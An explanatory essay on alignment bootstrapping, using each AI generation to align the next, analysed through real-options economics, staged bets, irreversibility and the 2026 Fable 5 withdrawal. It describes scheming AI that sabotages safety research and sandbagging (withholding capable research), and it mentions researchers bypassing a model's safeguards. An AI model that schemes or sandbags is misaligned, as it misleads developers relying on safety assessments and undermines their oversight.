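# Can each AI generation buy time to align the next?

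## What is the plan to align AI one generation at a time?

Alignment bootstrapping is a plan for making very capable AI systems safe by using each generation of AI to align the next. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have proposed versions of it. In *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?*, Dickens (2025), a critic of the plan, summarizes it in two steps. Developers first build an AI that can do AI research but cannot yet threaten humanity's survival. They then use it for alignment research, hoping to speed up that research enough to solve the remaining problems.

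A generation is one AI system in a series. Each system is more capable than the last, and its developer uses it to help build and check the next. N stands for any generation and N+1 for its successor.

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and overseers intend. Paul Christiano, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, similarly defined an aligned AI in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as one that is trying to do what people want it to do. Alignment describes an AI's motives. As the news site Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026) points out, an aligned AI could still fail for lack of ability or faithfully run a phishing campaign for a criminal.

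Scheming is a more dangerous form of misalignment in which an AI strategically pursues a hidden goal while appearing aligned. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses roughly this definition. An AI that cheats on a coding test because training rewarded cheating has misbehaved, but it is not necessarily scheming under this definition.

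### Why human researchers may not be enough

A standard way to align a model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's outputs and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. This works only as far as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) stated that humans will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, so current techniques will not scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

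Time is also a problem. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up AI capabilities research, and the more capable systems that result speed it up further. If safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably not finish it before systems arrive that they cannot control. The field is small. Transformer estimates that about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many did by 2025.

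Carlsmith also argues for aiming first at an intermediate system, an AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts. In principle, this should be no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence. So if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build the research system, and then have its help. If they could not, the research system might be the only way to get there. The argument doesn't establish that either approach would work, and Carlsmith accepts that expert-level research may not be enough, however much of it is done.

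Some people reject the approach altogether. In *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), Dickens objects that developers face a problem of unknown difficulty, judge it too hard for themselves, and propose to solve it with a technique nobody has ever used. This has some force as an argument for a global halt, which Dickens favours, but less as an argument for leaving the research to humans, since nobody has aligned a superintelligence that way either.

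### The loop from N to N+1

Bowkis and colleagues give the clearest description of the plan, though they wrote it down in order to criticise it. Each stage runs as follows:

1. Many copies of generation N, together with human researchers, look for ways to align generation N+1.
2. The project combines the results into a safety assessment, which is an estimate, with its evidence, of the probability that N+1 is not scheming.
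3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys N+1.
4. N+1 joins the workforce that studies and assesses N+2.

No earlier AI can check the first generation, so humans have to establish for themselves that it is not scheming. After that, the plan depends on each generation being only a little more capable than the last. Generation N may then be able to do the extra research needed to align N+1, even though it could never have aligned a system ten generations later.

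Early in the series, AI systems write code, run experiments and monitor other models, while people choose the research directions and interpret the results. Later, the AI systems also propose new methods and measurements and increasingly write the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare people's role at that point to a funding body reading the output of a research grant.

The safety assessment has to cover more than N+1's behaviour. N+1 will go on to do research itself, so the developer also needs to know whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess N+2. The assessment's estimate concerns scheming, which is only one kind of misalignment. A generation could honestly pass and still be overconfident or too eager to please, and it would bring those faults to its work on its successor.

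### How the idea developed

In the earliest versions of the plan, the AI only helped a human judge another AI. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a proposal by Christiano in which an overseer, Hugh, rates each action that an AI, Arthur, proposes. Hugh may consult another copy of Arthur before giving the rating. In this way, a weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter one, which can then oversee one smarter still.

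*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A human expert breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of the current AI, and combines the answers. The expert and the copies together should do somewhat better than one copy alone. Training then teaches the AI to predict the team's answers, and the cycle repeats with the better AI.

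They tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The AI learned almost as efficiently as one trained directly on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, while direct training needed tens of millions of solved questions. However, a hand-written program stood in for the human expert, so the experiments left open whether people can break up real research problems in this way. A plan to align superintelligence would depend on people being able to do something similar.

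In *Alignment MVP* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a larger role for the AI. His "minimal viable product" for alignment would be an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable AI. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not have to be fully aligned or have access to the open internet. Leike's main premise was that judging an idea is often easier than coming up with one, so people could pick the best of a hundred or a million AI-generated proposals. Much of the later dispute is about whether this premise holds for alignment research.

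In July 2023 OpenAI adopted the proposal and set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then use large amounts of computing power to align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

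The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported for Fortune that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had left. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that it never received anything close to the promised share of computing power, and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The episode provides little evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because the team never had the resources to test this on the scale it had planned. It does show that a developer can publicly adopt the plan without giving it enough resources.

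Of three proposals from 2025, Google DeepMind's leaves the least to the AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose using AI systems to help people oversee other AI systems. They expect AI to take on more safety tasks if automated research makes progress too fast for humans to follow. An automated safety researcher is not their main goal, though they say their approach could be used to build one. Like the plan as a whole, their approach assumes that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps. They leave goal drift and the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, but a long series of generations would have to deal with both.

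Sam Bowman's *Putting up Bumpers*, from Anthropic, sets out a plan for aligning early AGI (artificial general intelligence), here a system at about the level of human experts in at least some key fields. Developers would train the system, audit it by many largely independent methods, and look for the cause of any warning sign. They would then rewind the later part of training as far as necessary and try again. Once the system passes, it can take over significant parts of safety research. Bowman warns that each retry favours misaligned models that happen to pass the tests. He also doubts that the method will work for systems well beyond human level, so the automated researchers would have to find a better one for their successors.

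Joshua Clymer, a researcher at Redwood Research, goes furthest in a 2025 proposal that Bowkis and colleagues name as one of the models for their own. He says human safety researchers should "pass the buck" by working towards safely replacing themselves. The researchers would step back once AI systems were both more trustworthy than they are and more capable at everything the job requires. In one version, the AI's only task is to build a more capable successor that it can trust. This is a form of handover, the point at which AI systems take over nearly all work on building and aligning their successors.

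### Two ways to buy time

All of these proposals need time. People use "buying time" to mean either getting more safety work done per month or delaying the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes between outpacing the growth of capabilities and restraining it.

Suppose that aligning N+1 would take 24 months at the pace of today's human researchers, but N+1 will be ready in 12 months.

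| What happens | Months until N+1 | Safety work done, in human-pace months (24 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 12 | 12 |
| N makes safety work 4 times faster | 12 | 48 |
| N makes safety and capabilities work 4 times faster | 3 | 12 |
| N makes safety work 4 times faster, capabilities work 6 times | 2 | 8 |
| No help from AI, but a 6-month delay | 18 | 18 |
| Both 4 times faster, with a 3-month delay | 6 | 24 |

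When N speeds up alignment and capabilities work equally, alignment researchers get four times as much done per month, but they have finished no more by the time N+1 arrives than they would have without N's help. If N speeds up capabilities work more, they have finished less. The plan then buys time in the sense that researchers get more done each month, but it loses time because N+1 arrives sooner. A six-month delay without useful AI help does postpone N+1, but the alignment work is still unfinished when N+1 arrives.

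Leike acknowledged this danger in 2022, saying that a system built to speed up alignment research might be close to one that speeds up AI progress even more. It is uncertain how the pace of alignment research would compare with the pace of AI progress. A comment under Dickens's essay on AI companies suggests that a shortage of computing power could slow capabilities work more than alignment work. Dickens expects companies to put most of their AI systems on capabilities work, as they now do with their staff.

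The last row of the table shows why many supporters of automated research also want delay. With AI help, three extra months are enough, whereas humans alone would have needed twelve. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) treats automated research and delay as complementary, because safety progress takes time and enough of it has to happen at each stage before the next systems arrive.

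### Going on, waiting or stopping

Once the safety assessment for N+1 is ready, the developer has three choices. It can go on, deploying N+1 and starting on N+2. It can wait, using N while researchers collect more evidence or retrain N+1, as in Bowman's rewinding. Or it can stop and build nothing more capable than N. Being able to choose after seeing the evidence has value in itself, which economists call option value.

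Stopping would not necessarily waste N's work. Carlsmith notes that even AI systems below the level of top human experts could produce evidence that the problem is too hard, which might persuade others to stop too. Humanity could then decide never to build superintelligence, or look for other routes, such as having detailed emulations of human brains do the research.

Whether the developer chooses well depends on what it knows, and here the ways in which a stage can fail differ sharply. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish three:

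- N and the human researchers find no way to align N+1, and they know it.
- N is scheming and sabotages the research.
- The research is wrong, though N meant no harm, and nobody notices.

Failure is least harmful when the developer knows about it. The developer loses time and money, but can still wait or stop if it is willing to. After successful sabotage or an unnoticed error, the developer has a reassuring assessment of a dangerous system and continues in good faith. Better intentions would not help, because continuing is the right choice given the developer's evidence.

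Known failure and sabotage can also look alike from outside. A scheming AI can withhold good research that it is capable of doing, which researchers call sandbagging, without falsifying anything. A developer who sees only that N has found no solution may decide to give N more time. That is sensible if the problem is merely hard, but if N is sandbagging, it gives a scheming system more months inside the project.

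## What makes a staged bet worth more than a single one?

A staged bet lets people learn from one stage before they risk more on the next. An oil company can pay for a seismic survey before it pays for a rig, and a drug company can drop a compound after a bad early trial. Economists have studied such decisions since the 1970s. Their models can help us work out when a developer does better to build an intermediate generation than to go straight to the most capable system it wants.

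### Quasi-option value

The theory began with work on decisions about land and nature, such as Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner can leave a valley alone this year and still build on it next year, but cannot bring the valley back after building. If the planner will know more next year, waiting has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves out. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It matters only when uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn occur together.

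Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, set the idea out as a decision over two periods. Suppose that building now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period it earns 100 if things turn out well, which has a probability of 60%, and loses 100 if they turn out badly. A planner who holds off, but will learn nothing more before the second period, expects 20 from building then (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). A planner who will know the answer by then builds only in the good case and expects 60. The difference is the quasi-option value:

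quasi-option value = V̂(0) − V\*(0) = 60 − 20 = 40

Here V̂(0) is the expected value of holding off when the planner will learn before deciding, and V\*(0) is the expected value when the planner won't.

Building at once is worth 30 (10 from the first period plus an expected 20 from the second), so the planner should wait. If the first period earned 50 instead, building at once would be worth 70 and would be the right choice, even though the quasi-option value would still be 40. Quasi-option value strengthens the case for waiting, but the benefits of acting now can outweigh it. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their paper partly to clear up confusion on this point.

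Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result by considering a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain amounts with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. The average leaves out a planner's ability to wait and then choose based on what they learn.

### The value of waiting

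The same reasoning applies to a firm that can pay a fixed cost for a project whose value rises and falls unpredictably. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when the firm should pay. If the opportunity has a closing date, the firm can use backward induction, solving the last decision first. On the last day it can no longer wait, so it invests if the project is worth more than it costs. On the day before, it compares the gain from investing now with the value of keeping the opportunity for one more day, which it has already worked out. It then repeats this step for each earlier day, back to the present.

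The usual rule, to invest whenever benefits exceed costs, is wrong in most cases. If the interest rate is 2% and the project's value has a variance of 0.02 a year and no expected growth, a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. When the benefits only equal the cost, the firm gains nothing by investing today, but the right to invest later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

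Dixit and Pindyck's textbook *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994) gives the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year, and from next year the price will be either $300 or $100 permanently, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773. By waiting, the firm gives up a year's sales but avoids building a factory that would lose money if the price fell.

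In these examples, the firm gets the information just by waiting. This is only partly true for AI. A developer that waits will benefit from whatever safety researchers discover in the meantime, but it may not be able to learn how a more capable system behaves until somebody builds one.

### Learning by building

When only building provides the information, the conclusion reverses. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates uncertainty about how hard a project is, which ends only as the work gets done, from uncertainty about prices, which change whether or not the firm does anything. Pindyck gives a small example of each:

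- **How hard the work is.** The first phase of a project costs $1. There is a 50% chance that this finishes it and a 50% chance that it needs a second phase costing $4. The finished project is worth $2.80. The expected cost is $3, so a firm that had to commit to the whole project would expect to lose 20 cents. A firm that can quit after the first phase expects to gain 40 cents (0.5 × $2.80 − $1).
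- **What the inputs cost.** A project worth $3.20 costs $3 today, and next period it will cost either $2 or $4, with equal chances. Investing now gains 20 cents. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, has an expected gain of 60 cents.

The firm should start the first project immediately, even though it looks like a bad investment, because the firm can't learn how hard the work is by waiting. It should put off the second project, even though that one looks like a good investment.

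Fisher and Hanemann make the same distinction for land, and accept that the case for some development is stronger if only development yields the information. They doubt that this condition often holds in environmental decisions. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down, whereas finding out whether there is oil off the California coast takes exploratory wells. They add that the amount of development needed to get the information also matters, since a few wells are very different from a whole oil field.

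*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds this last point into a model of AI releases. A developer can try out a system on a limited number of users. The more users it includes, the more likely it is to learn about the harms, until it is certain to. If certainty requires including the whole population, a fully informative trial is the same as a full release. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of limiting access in order to learn.

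Alignment bootstrapping has a similar problem. Generation N is useful as a trial only if its developer can learn from it about aligning much more capable systems. If the developer can learn this only from systems almost as dangerous as the final one, the trial is nearly as risky as building the final system.

### Projects that can stop between stages

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, developed a general model of projects with many stages. The team pays for one stage at a time, learns a little more about the final benefit from each, and can quit at any point. The best rule at each stage assumes the team will follow the best rule at every later stage, so it is again found by backward induction.

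They derive a simple formula for projects that pay off only at the end. Let μ be the expected final benefit, σ its standard deviation (a measure of how uncertain it is), and C the expected cost of all the remaining stages. The team should continue if and only if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

The right-hand side is the average of the values of Y that are at least μ. The formula assumes the uncertainty shrinks in proportion to the remaining cost.

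Suppose C is 10. With no uncertainty, the team should continue only if the expected benefit is at least 10. When σ reaches about 12.5, it should continue even if the expected benefit is zero. When σ is 20, it should continue as long as the expected benefit is no lower than about −10, even though it must also pay the running costs. Continuing can make sense even when completing the project would lose money on average, because the team will complete it only if the news is good.

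This is why a stage can be worth buying for its information alone. Roberts and Weitzman point out that a seismic test adds nothing to the value of the oil underground. The test is worth paying for because the company may decide not to drill after seeing the results.

An intermediate generation of AI could be valuable in this way too, but it also does research. Many supporters of the plan think that people could not align the final system without that research. The example below leaves the research out at first, to show what the information is worth by itself.

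### A worked example

The numbers here are purely illustrative. A developer wants to build a very capable final system and has a method for aligning it.

- The method works with a probability of 60%.
- Success is worth +100, catastrophe −100, and stopping 0.
- An intermediate generation would cost 5 and carry a 5% risk of causing the catastrophe itself.
- If it doesn't, it provides a test of the method that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the method works.

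Going straight to the final system is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.

We can value the staged route by starting with the last decision, which is whether to go on after the test. The method works in 60 of 100 cases, and the test passes 54 of those. It doesn't work in the other 40, and the test wrongly passes 4 of those. The method therefore works in 54 of the 58 cases that pass, so going on after a pass is worth about +86. It works in only 6 of the 42 cases that fail, so going on after a fail is worth about −71. The developer should go on after a pass and stop after a fail.

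Now go back one step. Before the test, the developer has a 58% chance of a position worth 86 and a 42% chance of one worth 0, which comes to 50. Going back to the start, there is a 95% chance of reaching the test, a 5% chance of losing 100 before that, and a cost of 5:

0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 − 5 = 37.5

If the developer has to continue whatever the test result, reaching the test is worth only 20, and the staged route is worth 0.95 × 20 − 5 − 5 = 9.

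| Route | Success | Developer stops | Catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the final system | 60% | 0% | 40% | 20 |
| Intermediate generation, usable stop | 51.3% | 39.9% | 8.8% | 37.5 |
| Intermediate generation, no usable stop | 57% | 0% | 43% | 9 |

If the developer can stop partway, the staged route trades some chance of success for a much lower chance of catastrophe. If it can't stop, staging makes catastrophe slightly more likely than skipping the intermediate generation, because that generation adds its own danger and the developer doesn't act on what it learns from it.

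### What the staged route needs

Compared with going straight, the intermediate generation reduces the developer's expected value by 11 before counting the benefit of the test. Of this, 5 is a direct loss, 5 is the expected loss from an early catastrophe, and 1 is the expected loss from missing the final bet, worth 20, if that catastrophe happens. Being able to act on the test adds 28.5. The staged route is better only while this gain exceeds the 11, which depends on three conditions.

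**The test has to be informative.** If it is right with probability q, the staged route with a usable stop is worth 95q − 48, which is more than 20 only if q is above about 72%. A test that is right less than 60% of the time is worth nothing here, although it can beat a coin toss, because the developer starts out so confident in the method that it would do better to go on even after a fail.

**The developer has to be able to stop.** Suppose that after a bad result the developer can stop with probability u, and otherwise continues. At 90% accuracy, the staged route is then worth 9 + 28.5u, which is more than 20 if u is above about 39%. If the test is only 80% accurate, that threshold rises to 58%.

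**The stage itself has to be survivable.** With the 90% test and a stop that always works, going straight becomes the better choice once the intermediate generation's own risk of catastrophe exceeds about 17%. This limit is fairly high because going straight is so dangerous in the example. It doesn't establish whether a 17% risk would be acceptable.

Business researchers have a similar list. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on when firms should adopt AI, cites Adner and Levinthal's warning that not every series of decisions is a real option. The firm needs a credible right to act later, a limit on how much it can lose, and a meaningful decision still to make. A firm that habitually fails to abandon bad projects can't count on being able to stop, even if its plans allow for it.

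The staged route is worth more if the intermediate generation also does useful alignment research. Suppose this research raises the probability that the method works from 60% to 70%. The staged route is then worth 47 with a usable stop and 28 without one. Even without a stop, it beats going straight as long as the research raises the probability to about 66% or more. So a developer that would never stop could still have a reason to build an intermediate generation, but it would be relying entirely on the quality of that generation's research. A usable stop provides some protection if the research is poor.

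### Does irreversibility argue for delay or for speed?

Irreversible harm can be a reason for caution, but caution can have irreversible costs too. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) examines this for climate policy. A country that expects to learn more might cut emissions now, in case the damage proves severe and permanent, or limit spending on pollution controls, in case the damage proves small and the money can't be recovered. The better choice depends on which mistake would be worse if it couldn't be undone.

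Expecting to learn more can be a reason for either more or less caution now. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) models a society that uses a product which may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on total use over time. Scientists will know more by the second period. Better information lets society respond more efficiently later, so people have less reason to worry about the future and can use more of the product now. But society will also react more sharply to good or bad news, which makes the future more variable, and careful people prepare for this by using less now.

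The balance depends on people's attitudes to risk. In the main cases that Gollier and colleagues solve, better information justifies more caution now only if "prudence" is more than twice as large as risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future. For one standard family of preferences, this means relative risk aversion must be below 1. Published estimates range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory gives no general answer.

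Irreversibility is a further reason for caution, but it isn't always enough to reduce early use. In a simulation with relative risk aversion of 0.5, better information cut early use of the product from 10 units to 4 when society could reverse the accumulation, and to less than 2 when it couldn't. With relative risk aversion of 2, irreversibility and the effect of information alone worked in opposite directions, and better information sometimes reduced early use and sometimes increased it.

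Recent work on AI has produced a similar disagreement. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) replies that the best pace depends on how people learn. Discovering harms through real-world use generally favours faster adoption, and more so if people can reverse the adoption. *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* (Charlier) considers the harder case in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, yields the information. The usual argument for holding back can then disappear.

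These papers are about adopting a technology, and a developer deciding whether to build N+1 faces a mixture of their cases. It can learn some things by studying N for longer, which favours waiting. It can learn other things only from N+1. Gans's argument for speed is stronger when a decision can be reversed, but deploying N+1 may be hard to reverse.

A firm that waits can also lose the opportunity. In one version of McDonald and Siegel's model, the project's value can suddenly and permanently drop to zero, for instance because another firm brings out a better product. A higher chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate, so the firm should invest sooner. An AI developer faces similar pressure from external risk, meaning danger from outside the project, such as a rival's misaligned AI. Option models with rivals, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*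 (2025), examine how competition changes the timing.

### When one outcome is permanent ruin

In most of these models, a firm can lose at most the money it has spent. Roberts and Weitzman can recommend continuing a project with a negative expected benefit because the team can always stop without paying more. This reasoning fails if a stage can itself cause a catastrophe. After one, the developer would know its method was unsafe but would have no later decision in which to use that knowledge.

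The size of the loss also starts to dominate the calculation. The table below repeats the worked example with larger losses from catastrophe and everything else unchanged.

| Value of catastrophe | Straight to the final system | Intermediate generation, usable stop | Build neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 20 | 37.5 | 0 |
| −300 | −60 | 19.9 | 0 |
| −1,000 | −340 | −41.7 | 0 |

If catastrophe is valued at −300, building in stages turns a bad bet into a good one, which is the strongest case for doing so. At −1,000, the developer should build neither system. Even a perfect test would raise the value of the staged route to only 2, because the 5% risk in the intermediate generation already lowers it by 50. At −10,000, that risk would have to be below about 0.5% for the staged route to be worthwhile, even with a perfect test. Nobody can currently estimate such risks that precisely.

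Larger losses also change which test errors matter most. In the original example, an extra percentage point of false alarms does more harm than an extra point of missed failures, because the method usually works and stopping throws away a success. If catastrophe is five times as bad, an extra point of missed failures does over three times as much harm as an extra point of false alarms. Two tests that are both right 90% of the time could therefore differ greatly in value, and the more dangerous one would be the test that a misaligned system tends to pass.

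Another problem is that humanity cannot diversify a risk to its own survival. By contrast, Pindyck notes that uncertainty about how hard a project is can be largely diversifiable, since investors can spread their money over many unrelated projects so that one failure hardly matters. An expected value of 37.5 might be a good guide for somebody who will make hundreds of such bets, but it is much less reassuring when the first catastrophe rules out all the later ones.

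Stopping may not be safe either, although the example gives it a value of 0. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing down AI, separates the danger of moving to a more capable system from the danger of having the current one in use. A pause removes the first danger while it lasts, but the second continues every month. If stopping after a failed test left a 20% chance of catastrophe, from generation N itself or from a rival, the staged route in the original example would be worth about 29.5 instead of 37.5. It would beat going straight as long as that chance was below about 44%.

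Gan reports the risk of catastrophe separately from the value of AI services to customers and does not convert one into the other. A regulator sets a ceiling on the risk and then looks at how much the ceiling reduces that value. Nobody has to put a value on the loss of human control, but somebody still has to choose the ceiling, and monthly risks add up quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives 1% a month for each company as an example of a ceiling. A company that ran at that level for a year would have about an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe.

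## Which steps keep later options open, and which close them?

In the worked example, building in stages helped mainly because the developer could act on a bad result. A real developer may want to respond to one by withdrawing generation N, slowing down, changing its alignment method or giving N's work back to people. Whether it can depends on what it has already done with N. The table ranks six steps, roughly from most to least reversible.

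| Step | What the developer can still do | What takes those choices away |
|---|---|---|
| Training N | All four | Theft of the model |
| Using N internally | All four, at a growing cost | Dependence on N, and discoveries that N makes |
| Offering N as a hosted service | Withdraw or modify N within hours | Customers who can't do without N |
| Publishing N's methods | Change its own method | Rivals who adopt the published one |
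| Releasing N's weights | Slow down or change method for N+1, but not withdraw N | The first download |
| Letting N run research unaided | All four on paper | People losing the ability to judge or do the research |

The last two rows could arguably be swapped, because a company can switch off its own research agents but nobody can recall a downloaded model. Unaided research comes last here because it can leave the developer unable to tell whether it should stop.

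### Training and internal use

After training N, the developer can retrain it, delete it or leave it unused. These options last only while the developer has the sole copy of the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. As Lawfare explains, anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. The option to withdraw N therefore depends partly on good security.

Anthropic kept its options open in this way in April 2026. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company published a 244-page account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected companies access so they could strengthen their defences before less careful developers had similar models. Less than three months later, it released a model of the same class with safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level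 model for general use* (2026). If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April, it could not have added safeguards to the copies afterwards.

Internal use makes N harder to withdraw, even if nobody outside the company has ever used it. Engineers build tools around N, give it access to their systems and stop practising the tasks it does for them.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

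When customers use a model through a hosted service, the developer keeps the weights and runs the model on computers it controls, so it can change the model or cut off access. The US government tested this control in June 2026.

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a few partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government used export controls to forbid access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lawfare describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

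Withdrawing generation N is much easier when the previous generation is still running and people still trust it. At 5:21pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script that greeted Fable 5 every minute or so, and it got an error at 9:59pm. New sessions switched to the user's default model or to the older Opus 4.8, 9to5Mac reported.

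The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

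The withdrawal could not undo what people had already done with Fable 5's answers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which helps it investigate misuse but not retract answers. Withdrawing the model also had a downside. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) expected foreign customers to be warier of American AI if Washington could disable it. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, but it objected that recalling models over such narrow bypasses would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

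Unclear rules make withdrawals more disruptive, because neither customers nor developers can plan for the next one. Conner (2026) noted in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, leaving it unclear which models the framework covers.

This was also an easy case, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and probably few customers depended on it. Withdrawing a system that hospitals and banks had relied on for years would be much harder, even though the technical step would be the same.

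### Patches and pivots

In *Real Option AI*, Buhai (2025) distinguishes patches, such as Anthropic's new classifier, from pivots, such as a new base model. Patches are cheap and easy to reverse, while pivots cost more and are harder to reverse. Buhai treats both as real options and works out when a firm should use each.

The model has one firm, which privately observes the state of its product, z, a combination of technical quality and reputation that changes unpredictably. A patch costs K₁ and moves z to a target z₁\*, while a pivot costs more, K₂, and moves z to z₂\*. Outsiders see only noisy reports of z, and the firm decides how often to publish them. Buyers adopt the product once their estimate of z is high enough.

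The best policy has two triggers. The firm patches if z falls to β₁, pivots if z rises to β₂, and waits in between. At each trigger, waiting is worth exactly as much as acting:

V(β₁) = V(z₁\*) − K₁ and V(β₂) = V(z₂\*) − K₂

Here V(z) is the value of the firm when its product is in state z. A firm that follows this policy will have long quiet spells, bursts of patches and occasional pivots, which is the pattern Buhai sees in AI releases. It also benefits from announcing short periods without publications near each trigger, because these stop it from wavering between waiting and acting.

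Reversibility matters in the model when the firm has debts. If the firm defaults, its creditors take over and may have to pay to carry out a patch or pivot. Buhai proves that debt reduces the firm's total value by at most the expected present value of the larger of these two costs. For example, if the larger cost were $100 million, default were certain in five years and the interest rate were 5%, debt could reduce the firm's value by at most about $78 million. If creditors could patch for free, debt would not affect when patches happen, though it could still delay a pivot.

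Engineers can make changes easier to reverse by saving earlier versions, rolling out changes in stages and making components separately replaceable. Buhai suggests that regulators certify reversibility using practical tests, such as measuring how long it takes to return to an earlier version. Such a test would suit alignment bootstrapping well, since a developer could rehearse going back from generation N to its predecessor before needing to do so.

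The rest of the model fits less well. It leaves out rivals and counts only the value to the firm and its buyers, so a release that endangers everybody else could look efficient. It calls a step "reversible" if a new owner could redo it cheaply, even if the harm it caused could not be undone. The quiet periods could also hide safety results just before a major release, when outsiders most need them. Buhai sets out how to test the model's predictions but has not yet done so.

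### Methods, weights and discoveries

A developer that publishes N's methods can change its own approach later, but it cannot stop other people from using the old one. Publishing an alignment method also lets outside researchers look for mistakes its inventors missed. The tradeoff is worse for methods that mainly make AI more capable, because rivals can use them to shorten the developer's lead.

Releasing a model's weights closes more options. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. If Fable 5 had been available to download, the June order could have shut down the official download but not deleted the copies people already had. The new classifier would not have helped much either, because it is a separate system and people running their own copies could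 leave it out.

Theft has the same effect, and the developer may not find out about it. In either case, the developer can still slow its own work on N+1, but anyone with a copy of N can use it to help build their own successor.

A model can also have irreversible effects while only its developer is using it. Suppose N found a mathematical weakness in the cryptography that protects the internet. The developer could keep the details secret, but deleting N would not make the old encryption strong again. Another company's model might find the same weakness, so secrecy might only give people time to replace the weak systems. Discovering a much cheaper way to train powerful AI would also be irreversible, because the researchers would still know the method after a pause.

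### When people can no longer take the work back

When N runs research unaided, it plans the studies, carries them out and writes up the conclusions. The developer can still switch N off, but only people who can recognise bad research will know when to do it, and somebody then has to take over the research.

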